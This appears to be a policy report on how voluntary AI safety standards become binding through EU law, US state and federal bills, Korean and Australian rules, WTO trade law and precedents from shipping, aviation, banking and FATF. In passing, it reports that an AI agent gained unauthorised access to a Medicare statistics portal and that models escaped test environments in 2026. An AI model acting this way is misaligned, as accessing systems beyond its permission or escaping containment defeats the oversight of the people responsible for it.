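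Lawmakers can also leave a standard voluntary and reward companies that follow it. Since January 2026, Texas has given a legal defence to companies that discover their own breach of its AI law through an internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The EU's presumption of conformity also rewards companies for following standards, but in a more elaborate way.

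Governments can make a voluntary standard binding through purchasing contracts. The Pentagon requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST's SP 800-171, guidance that is not binding by itself, and in November 2025 it began phasing in a requirement that they prove their compliance. A government that buys frontier models could likewise require a report on the novice trial, though a developer could avoid this by giving up the contract.

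Finally, a court can use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Suppose the victims of a biological attack sued the developer whose model had helped the attacker. Their lawyers would compare the developer's tests with published methods, even if no law required those methods. Following a standard would help the developer's defense but might not protect it from liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although most tug owners didn't supply radios. A court could likewise decide that the AI industry's usual testing is inadequate.

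This last route requires no new statute, but it usually starts only after someone has been harmed. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to write a duty of care for AI companies into federal law. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

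### How a European standard gets its legal effect

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, and separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 9, for example, requires a risk management system for high-risk AI but doesn't specify which tests screening software must pass. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail:

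1. The European Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements it wants standards for.
2. Experts draft the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission assesses whether each text covers the requirements properly.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Under Article 40, anyone who follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

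Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and a national authority asks how it meets Article 9. If the company has followed a cited risk management standard, the authority must presume that the company complies unless it finds evidence otherwise. Without a cited standard, the company must justify its own method. The presumption covers only the subject of the standard, so following a standard on logging doesn't help the company answer a complaint about bias. For some biometric systems, a company that fully applies harmonised standards can also assess its own product instead of paying an outside body.

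The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and later updated the request as M/613. It covers ten subjects. Nannini and colleagues list seven main drafts:

| Draft | Subject | Articles of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
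| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |

All of these concern high-risk systems. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but M/613 does not include any, so none of the drafts will contain a method for the novice trial.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. Citing it would achieve little because the standard lets each organisation decide which risks to accept. The Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company cannot lower that protection by choosing to accept more risk.

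The standard also applies to an organisation, while the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply to each system, so a certified company could still sell a system that breaks the law. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities and for monitoring products after sale. The European committee therefore wrote its own quality management standard, prEN 18286.

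International standards work still enters European law where the subject is narrow enough. The drafts on logging and evaluating language systems have both European and ISO/IEC numbers because Europe is adopting texts from SC 42. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work that prEN 18286 will require, but it will have to show how its system meets the remaining requirements.

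### Late standards and new deadlines

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 only the quality management draft had been through public enquiry, and the other six were still working drafts. The European standards bodies then aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission began assessing drafts before public enquiry to save time. The Commission does not appear to have cited any AI Act standard in the Official Journal by early December 2026.

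Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, which would have left companies with obligations but no standards. The EU therefore changed the dates through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation 2026/1744 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
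| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

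The EU AI Act will take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the standards bodies can't delay the rules by working slowly. Even if the bodies publish every standard by the end of 2026, only eleven months will remain before the first deadline for the Commission to cite them and for companies to adapt.

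If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt *common specifications*, its own technical requirements, which give the same presumption of conformity. The power to do this is a useful threat, though the Commission would probably need many of the same experts to write the specifications.

### One promise on its way into EU law

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some voluntary practices of this kind into legal requirements, and the EU has done so most fully.

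Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties are as general as many of the voluntary commitments. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

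Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from companies, governments and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security keeps the Seoul structure but gives regulators far more to check:

- **Framework:** The company must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
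- **Thresholds:** It must define measurable levels of risk, explain why it considers them acceptable and allow a safety margin.
- **Tests:** It must use state-of-the-art evaluations, in most cases including some by independent outsiders. The code lists studies of human uplift, such as the novice trial, among the possible methods.
- **Decision:** It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
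- **Report:** It must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

Companies still set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. A developer that tolerates an increase of 25 percentage points in novices' success rate could sign the code, but it would have to defend that figure to the AI Office, which could reject its reasoning. Companies can also still revise their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause, but the code requires them to explain changes to the AI Office.

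Commitment 8 of the code also requires companies to assign internal responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the assignment of responsibilities into a detailed checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Much of this overlaps with the White House accord, which includes an in-house safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could use largely the same arrangements for both, but only regulators in Europe could ask to see them.

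About two dozen companies signed the whole code in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories. OpenAI describes signing the code as one way American companies have coordinated internationally.

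A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55. Meta, which did not sign, has to show by other means that it complies, and can expect more questions. Signing does not guarantee that a company complies, because the code does not give a presumption of conformity. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

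The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Omnibus left that date unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Commission can now demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. There is no public sign yet of a fine, so nobody knows how the AI Office will treat a weak threshold.

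### What American states require and reward

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their thresholds and use of outside assessors, and describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

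SB 53 does not name a standard or require a company to follow one. A company could describe a very loose approach in its framework and comply with that part of the law. But once the framework is public, the company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not following it. If the company writes that it will run the novice trial by a particular ISO method, it must use that method until it changes the framework. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

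This could discourage precise promises, since a vague framework is harder to break. It also leaves a careful developer more exposed to fines than a careless one. The fine is small for companies of this size, so publicity probably matters more.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as an answer to the risk that lawmakers act too early or too late, which also worried NIST. The law lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that government can check and use in later laws. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the state will rely more on trusting companies than on checking their evidence.

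New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and notes that these laws hold developers to their safety commitments. This improves on the White House commitments because a state attorney general can now sue over a broken promise.

Other states have rewarded companies for following a framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required businesses that used high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. It also gave a defence to companies that followed one of them and corrected their own breaches. Colorado postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law on automated decisions that appears to drop both the programme and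 the defence. A company that bought certification mainly for the Colorado defence would have wasted much of what it spent.

The Texas defence is still available and refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile. Texas therefore does not have to amend its law when the profile changes, but NIST, a federal agency, can change what counts as good practice under the defence by revising its own document. President Trump has already told the agency to rewrite the framework on which the profile is based.

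### South Korea's law and Australia's plan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of advanced models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. Under the Act, the government must also promote AI standards and support voluntary certification. Public bodies that want to use AI in sensitive areas must give priority to certified products, which gives companies a reason to get certified.

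The penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that breaches the duties on advanced models can be fined only if it ignores an official order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer will comply mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

Australia wants to go further, but has not yet written the law. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident and announced six duties for frontier developers. As listed by Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, they must:

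- keep models secure during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- notify the government quickly of significant incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards evolve.

The last duty could bring future standards into Australian law without an amendment for each one. Its effect depends largely on whether it covers any standard, only those the new AI safety regulator recognises, or only those a developer accepts. The government plans to introduce legislation in early 2027 but has not settled which companies it will cover or how large the penalties will be. It has also floated a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm.

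| Law or plan | Role of standards | Who sets the limit for a dangerous capability | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Code of practice now, perhaps harmonised standards later | The company, subject to the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Company describes how it uses them | The company | $1 million per violation |
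| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Voluntary certification, with priority in public purchasing | The company, subject to ministry orders | 30 million won |
| Australia's plan | Companies update practices as standards evolve | Undecided | Undecided |

The three laws in force are similar enough that a developer releasing the same model in Brussels, San Francisco and Seoul could use one framework and one set of tests for all three. But none of the laws sets a numerical limit on how much a model may help someone build a weapon, so the developer would still set that limit in its own framework.

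### The bills before Congress

Some American lawmakers want the government to set that limit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who sets the requirements | Who assesses models | Status |
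|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | The government, which must approve each release | Independent verification organisations | Introduced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly the companies, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Revised text |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill and the only one with formal support from both parties. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, which would have covered the test environments from which models escaped in 2026. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so victims would depend less on showing that a developer had ignored a standard.

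Most of the bill would not apply for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long, but it leaves little time to write standards, since an SC 42 project can take three years or more. So the Commerce Department would probably have to write its own requirements, starting from NIST guidance or an industry text. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced according to Targeted News Service, would face a similar problem, because officials need criteria before they can approve or refuse a model.

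The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a July version of the FRONTIER Act that would have required large developers to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry practices into their frameworks. This is stronger than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it does so. An outside auditor would check annually whether the company followed its framework. Officials would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

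The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this approach because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law and uses the industry's specialists. The tobacco tests show why that matters. But the July summary defines protection as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private organisation hired by the developer would have to make that political judgement.

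Bills in Congress have also moved away from overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would have restricted those laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act was aimed at laws like SB 53 and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers would then face one national minimum and possibly several stricter state rules.

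None of the three bills is likely to pass before they lapse at the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, and any bill that passes will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Private bodies writing public law

When a law relies on standards, the people who draft them gain some of the legislature's power without facing voters. Many of these drafters work for the companies that will have to comply. The public may also have to pay to read the standards. For example, a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs.

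Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made this objection harder to dismiss. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre because the crushed stone under the building contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked how to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, because the Commission had requested it and cited it in the Official Journal, and that the court could therefore interpret it. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract.

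Keeping a standard behind a paywall is hard to justify if it is part of the law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people need to be able to read the rules that govern products. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

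The ruling should let people read the AI Act standards once the Commission has cited them. It does not cover drafts, or international standards that the EU has not adopted, so ISO/IEC 42001 can stay on sale. ISO and IEC have gone to court over the Commission's release of European standards based on their texts. They fear losing sales income that helps pay for their work. That concern is reasonable, but governments could address it by paying for free public access.

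Access to standards is a separate issue from who makes the decisions. Defenders of the EU system argue that elected lawmakers set the essential requirements and that standards only supply technical detail. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one. Companies can also prove compliance without following the standard.

The Commission's check is the best of these safeguards, provided the Commission has enough staff to do it properly. The freedom to comply in another way is worth less, because a small company can seldom afford to justify its own method. The line between a political requirement and a technical detail is also often unclear. For example, engineers on a committee may end up deciding how much more often screening software is allowed to wrongly reject women than men, which is partly a question about equality.

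Pressure for more openness is growing. On 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the US Senate in September that government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory.

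Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by referring to standards only for methods of measurement. For the novice trial, they, or a regulator accountable to them, could set the largest acceptable increase in success, and the standard could specify how to recruit participants, run the tasks and calculate the result.

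## How trade law and international regimes spread obligations

When a government writes a standard into its own law, foreign companies that sell there have to follow it too. The World Trade Organization (WTO) therefore has rules that favour international standards when its 166 members make such laws. Regimes for shipping, aviation, banking and money laundering have gone further, turning voluntary texts into obligations that few countries can ignore without serious consequences.

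### What the TBT Agreement requires

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, covers technical regulations, meaning mandatory rules about a product or how a company makes it. Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than it needs to for a legitimate aim, such as national security or human health and safety. Two other provisions give international standards their weight:

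- **Article 2.4:** A government that regulates must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for its rules, even if the standards are not quite finished. It may depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving its aim.
- **Article 2.5:** If a regulation pursues an aim that Article 2.2 names and is in accordance with an international standard, other countries must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise.

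Suppose SC 42 published a method for the novice trial on biological weapons, and Canada wanted to require the trial for automated laboratory machines with a built-in AI model. Article 2.4 would push Canada towards the SC 42 method, and Article 2.5 would protect its law from most complaints if it followed the method closely. A law against biased recruitment software would not get this protection, because Article 2.2 does not name discrimination.

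Article 5.4 has a similar rule for testing and certification procedures. Members must also accept foreign test results "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as reliable as their own. Canada could therefore still insist on its own trial.

If no international standard exists, as is now the case for dangerous-capability tests, a government must notify other members of its draft rule and consider their comments. In an emergency, it can adopt the rule first and notify them afterwards.

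The agreement doesn't name the bodies that can write international standards. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it agreed on six principles for developing them:

- **Transparency:** the body publishes its plans and drafts, and allows time for comments.
- **Openness:** relevant bodies from all WTO members can take part.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers or countries, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
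- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets a real regulatory or market need.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- **Development dimension:** the body helps developing countries to participate.

Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, not the name of the body. On this view, IEEE standards could qualify as well as ISO ones. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, applied the openness principle in 2012 when it refused to treat a regional agreement on protecting dolphins as an international standardising body because new countries could join only by invitation.

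The G7's Hiroshima code would probably fail the same test, as would a text from an industry authority whose founders alone decided who could join. SC 42 is open to every country, though participation is still uneven. Low- and middle-income economies make up more than 70% of WTO members, but developing economies supply only 38% of the participants in ISO and IEC's work on AI standards, according to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*.

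The principles have also spread beyond the WTO. *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) examines 260 regional agreements and describes how the committee's work has inspired their negotiators.

### How a voluntary standard defeated a European law on sardines

The leading case on Article 2.4 is about canned sardines. In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, adopted a voluntary standard for them. The standard reserved the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Companies could sell 20 other species as "X sardines", where X was a country, a region or the name of the species.

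In 1989 the European Communities, as the EU was known in trade law, adopted a stricter rule, under which only *Sardina pilchardus* could carry the name at all. Peru cans a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*, and could not sell it in Europe even as "Peruvian sardines". It took the case to the WTO in 2001 and won, and Europe appealed. The Appellate Body's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2002), mostly upheld the first ruling. It dealt with four main disputes:

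1. **Whether the Codex text counted.** Europe argued that only standards adopted by consensus qualify. The judges noted that ISO and IEC's definition of a standard requires consensus, but that the negotiators of the TBT Agreement had left this out of theirs.
2. **Whether it was relevant.** Europe said its rule concerned only *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.
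3. **Whether Europe had used it as a basis.** Europe thought a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The judges required a much closer one. They held that a law cannot have a standard as its basis if it contradicts that standard, and that a government may not pick only the parts it likes.
4. **Whether the standard suited Europe's aims.** Europe wanted to protect consumers, keep the market transparent and ensure fair competition. The judges held that Peru had to prove the standard could achieve these aims, reversing the first ruling on this point. Peru succeeded, because the evidence did not show that consumers in most European countries had always understood "sardines" to mean only the local species.

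In 2003 the EU changed its law to let companies sell other species as "sardines" if they added the scientific name. The change resulted from a document that no country had to follow, and it applied in all 15 countries that were then members.

Under the ruling, a country may have to use an AI standard that it voted against, and an SC 42 draft can pass with a quarter of the votes opposed. A specification that passed by 18 votes to 16 might count too, although opponents could invoke the consensus principle against it.

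The ruling also leaves room for stricter limits. Suppose an SC 42 standard let a model raise novices' success rate by up to 15 percentage points, and Canada set its limit at 5. Canada could argue that a limit of 15 cannot deliver the safety it wants, and the complaining country would have to prove otherwise. The agreement's preamble recognises that countries may protect health at the levels they consider appropriate. Canada would find it harder to justify inventing its own way of recruiting participants or calculating the result. Trade law is therefore more likely to align countries' test methods than their limits.

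### Why trade law reaches only part of AI

The TBT Agreement covers goods, but people use most frontier models over the internet. A laboratory machine is clearly a good and a chatbot subscription looks like a service, but a model that people download could be either. WTO members have long argued over how to classify digital products, and had not yet taken up the question for AI systems when the WTO published its report. The separate agreement on services has no equivalent of the TBT Agreement's Article 2.4. It provides only that certain licensing and technical rules take account of international standards. About 40% of members have made no specific commitments on computer services.

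Rules about how a developer manages itself may also fall outside the TBT Agreement, which covers products and the processes for making them. A law requiring companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001 would be less clearly covered than one requiring a test of each model.

Governments discuss AI in the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) committee. China, the EU, Kenya and others have notified it of rules that address AI. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, counted 47 formal concerns that members had raised there about digital products by summer 2025. Some governments that faced complaints replied that the agreement did not cover the issue. The WTO presents these discussions as a way to settle disagreements early, but Lachmann finds that many, especially those involving China, the EU and the United States, are closer to political confrontation than technical dialogue.

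If talks fail, a government can bring a formal dispute. Lachmann reports that 11 of the 57 disputes involving the TBT Agreement led to findings under it. None had directly concerned AI regulation by September 2025. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since the end of 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing country can therefore keep a ruling from taking legal force by appealing it. The EU, China and some other members have agreed on a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

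Security exceptions weaken the rules further. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets members protect their essential security interests, and some have used it to defend export restrictions on products used in AI. In 2019 a WTO panel held that panels may review such claims, but the United States insists that each country decides for itself. Preventing biological attacks is clearly a security aim. The TBT Agreement also lets members withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security, so a government could probably keep a classified threshold secret even if it made the test compulsory.

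The most serious limit of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is that it does not require any country to regulate. Article 2.4 applies only "where technical regulations are required", so a country with no rules on frontier models cannot breach it. If SC 42 published a standard for these models, the United States could leave it out of federal law without breaking any WTO rule. Cihon was right that the agreement helps standards spread, but only among governments that have already decided to act. Other regimes have put pressure on governments that had not yet decided to act.

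### Shipping

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A British inquiry blamed the company's managers as well as the crew. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency whose members are governments, adopted voluntary guidelines on safety management in 1989 and turned them into the International Safety Management Code in 1993. The next year, governments added the code to the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS). The code became mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers on 1 July 1998, and for most other large cargo ships in 2002.

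The code resembles ISO/IEC 42001. Under it, a shipping company writes its own safety procedures, gives someone on shore direct access to top management, and audits itself. The country where the ship is registered, or an organisation acting for it, then issues certificates.

SOLAS would have achieved little without port inspections, because many owners register their ships in countries with lax oversight. Inspectors at the ports where ships unload cargo can detain any foreign ship that lacks valid certificates, even if the country where it is registered never joined SOLAS.

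Governments can also update SOLAS quickly. Most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. An AI treaty could use the same method to keep its tests current. But if it weighted objections by computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block any amendment alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the country had about three-quarters of the computing performance in its dataset.

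A familiar weakness of the code is that port inspectors can easily check whether a ship has a certificate, but not whether its crew follows the procedures the certificate covers. The cruise ship *Costa Concordia* held valid safety management certificates in 2012, when its captain steered it too close to an Italian island and 32 people died.

### Aviation

The 1944 Chicago Convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose governing council of states adopts standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Members must follow them as far as practicable. A country that cannot or does not want to comply with a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. In return, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if these meet the minimum standards.

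For decades nobody checked systematically whether governments supervised their airlines properly. The United States began doing so in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. If the American regulator finds that a foreign government does not meet ICAO standards, that country's airlines cannot add services to the United States. The regulator downgraded India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021, then restored both after they improved. ICAO made its own audits of governments mandatory in 1999, and the EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006.

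Here the pressure is on the government, because a weak regulator costs all of its country's airlines money and so gives them a reason to ask for stricter supervision.

Mutual trust between regulators can also spread mistakes. Regulators around the world approved Boeing's 737 MAX largely by relying on the American regulator, which had left much of the checking to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. If most countries relied on CAISI to test American models, they would take a similar risk.

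### Banking

The central banks of ten leading economies created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after Germany's Herstatt Bank failed. Wheeler's article for Brookings wrongly places its creation after the 2008 financial crisis, which led the committee to write its third set of rules, Basel III. The date matters because the committee took 14 years to produce its first accord and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply.

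That accord, from 1988, set a common pass mark, which AI standards still lack. A bank had to hold capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary business loan of $100 million had a weight of 100% and so required $8 million of capital, while a mortgage of the same size had a weight of 50% and required $4 million.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no legal power, so each country had to write its capital rules into national law. Many did so to protect their banks' access to New York and London. American and British regulators had agreed on common capital rules in 1987, which gave Japan and others reason to fear that their banks would face restrictions in both cities. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the 1988 Basel Accord.

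The capital ratio depended on the risk weights given to assets, and banks found ways to make their assets look safer. Under Basel II, from 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate risk. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, won permission to do this in June 2007 and needed emergency support in September. A common threshold for AI would have the same problem if developers decided how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities.

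### Money laundering

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and its experts published 40 recommendations the following year. Governments agree to follow the recommendations but sign no treaty. Teams from other member countries visit each country, read its laws and judge how well they work.

In 2000 FATF began publishing a list of uncooperative countries, which initially had 15 names. Most were not FATF members and had played no part in writing FATF's recommendations. Banks elsewhere treated customers from listed countries as riskier, which made payments slower and more expensive. By 2006 all the listed countries had made enough changes to come off the list. FATF now uses a "black list" for the worst cases and a "grey list" for countries that have promised to improve. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, IMF, 2021) estimates that grey-listing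 reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has been much better at changing laws than at stopping crime. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to apply them effectively. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized only about 0.2% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Banks also sometimes drop customers in poor countries because checking them costs too much.

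| Regime | Who wrote the standard | What made states comply | Time taken | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship safety | Governments in the IMO | Ports can detain ships | 9 years from guidelines to the first binding rules | Valid certificates on badly run ships |
| Aviation | ICAO's council of states | Airlines lose access to routes | 48 years from treaty to American checks on governments | Reliance on one regulator that made a mistake |
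| Basel | Central banks of ten rich economies | Access to financial centres | 14 years to the first accord, then 4 to apply it | Banks understated their risks |
| FATF | G7 experts and invited countries | Listing makes banking more expensive | 10 years from recommendations to the first list | Good laws with little effect on crime |

### Proposals to do the same for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues drew on several of these precedents to propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. For the novice trial, it would check whether British law requires the trial and a British regulator enforces that law. Britain would still supervise its own developers, so the organisation would need few staff and would see few trade secrets.

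Under the proposal, participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to do both to keep its own certificate. The proposal excludes military AI, which governments would be least willing to open to outsiders.

The import ban would be difficult to apply because almost any product might involve AI in its design or manufacture, and customs officers cannot detect this by inspecting a shipment. The ban could also break WTO rules against treating members differently, unless an exception applied. One encouraging precedent is an American law that banned shrimp from countries without a certified programme to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the law's aim but ruled against the United States, partly because it had demanded essentially the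 same programme from every exporting country and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The Appellate Body approved a more flexible version in 2001. An AI ban would be more likely to be upheld if certification accepted different laws that achieve the same level of safety.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on chips to spread obligations. The paper proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and then developing common safeguards, monitoring compliance and eventually inspecting data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, giving countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

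A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with certified oversight import the most advanced chips. It would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and on-chip security features. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, and the test would not reveal the content of the work to the auditor.

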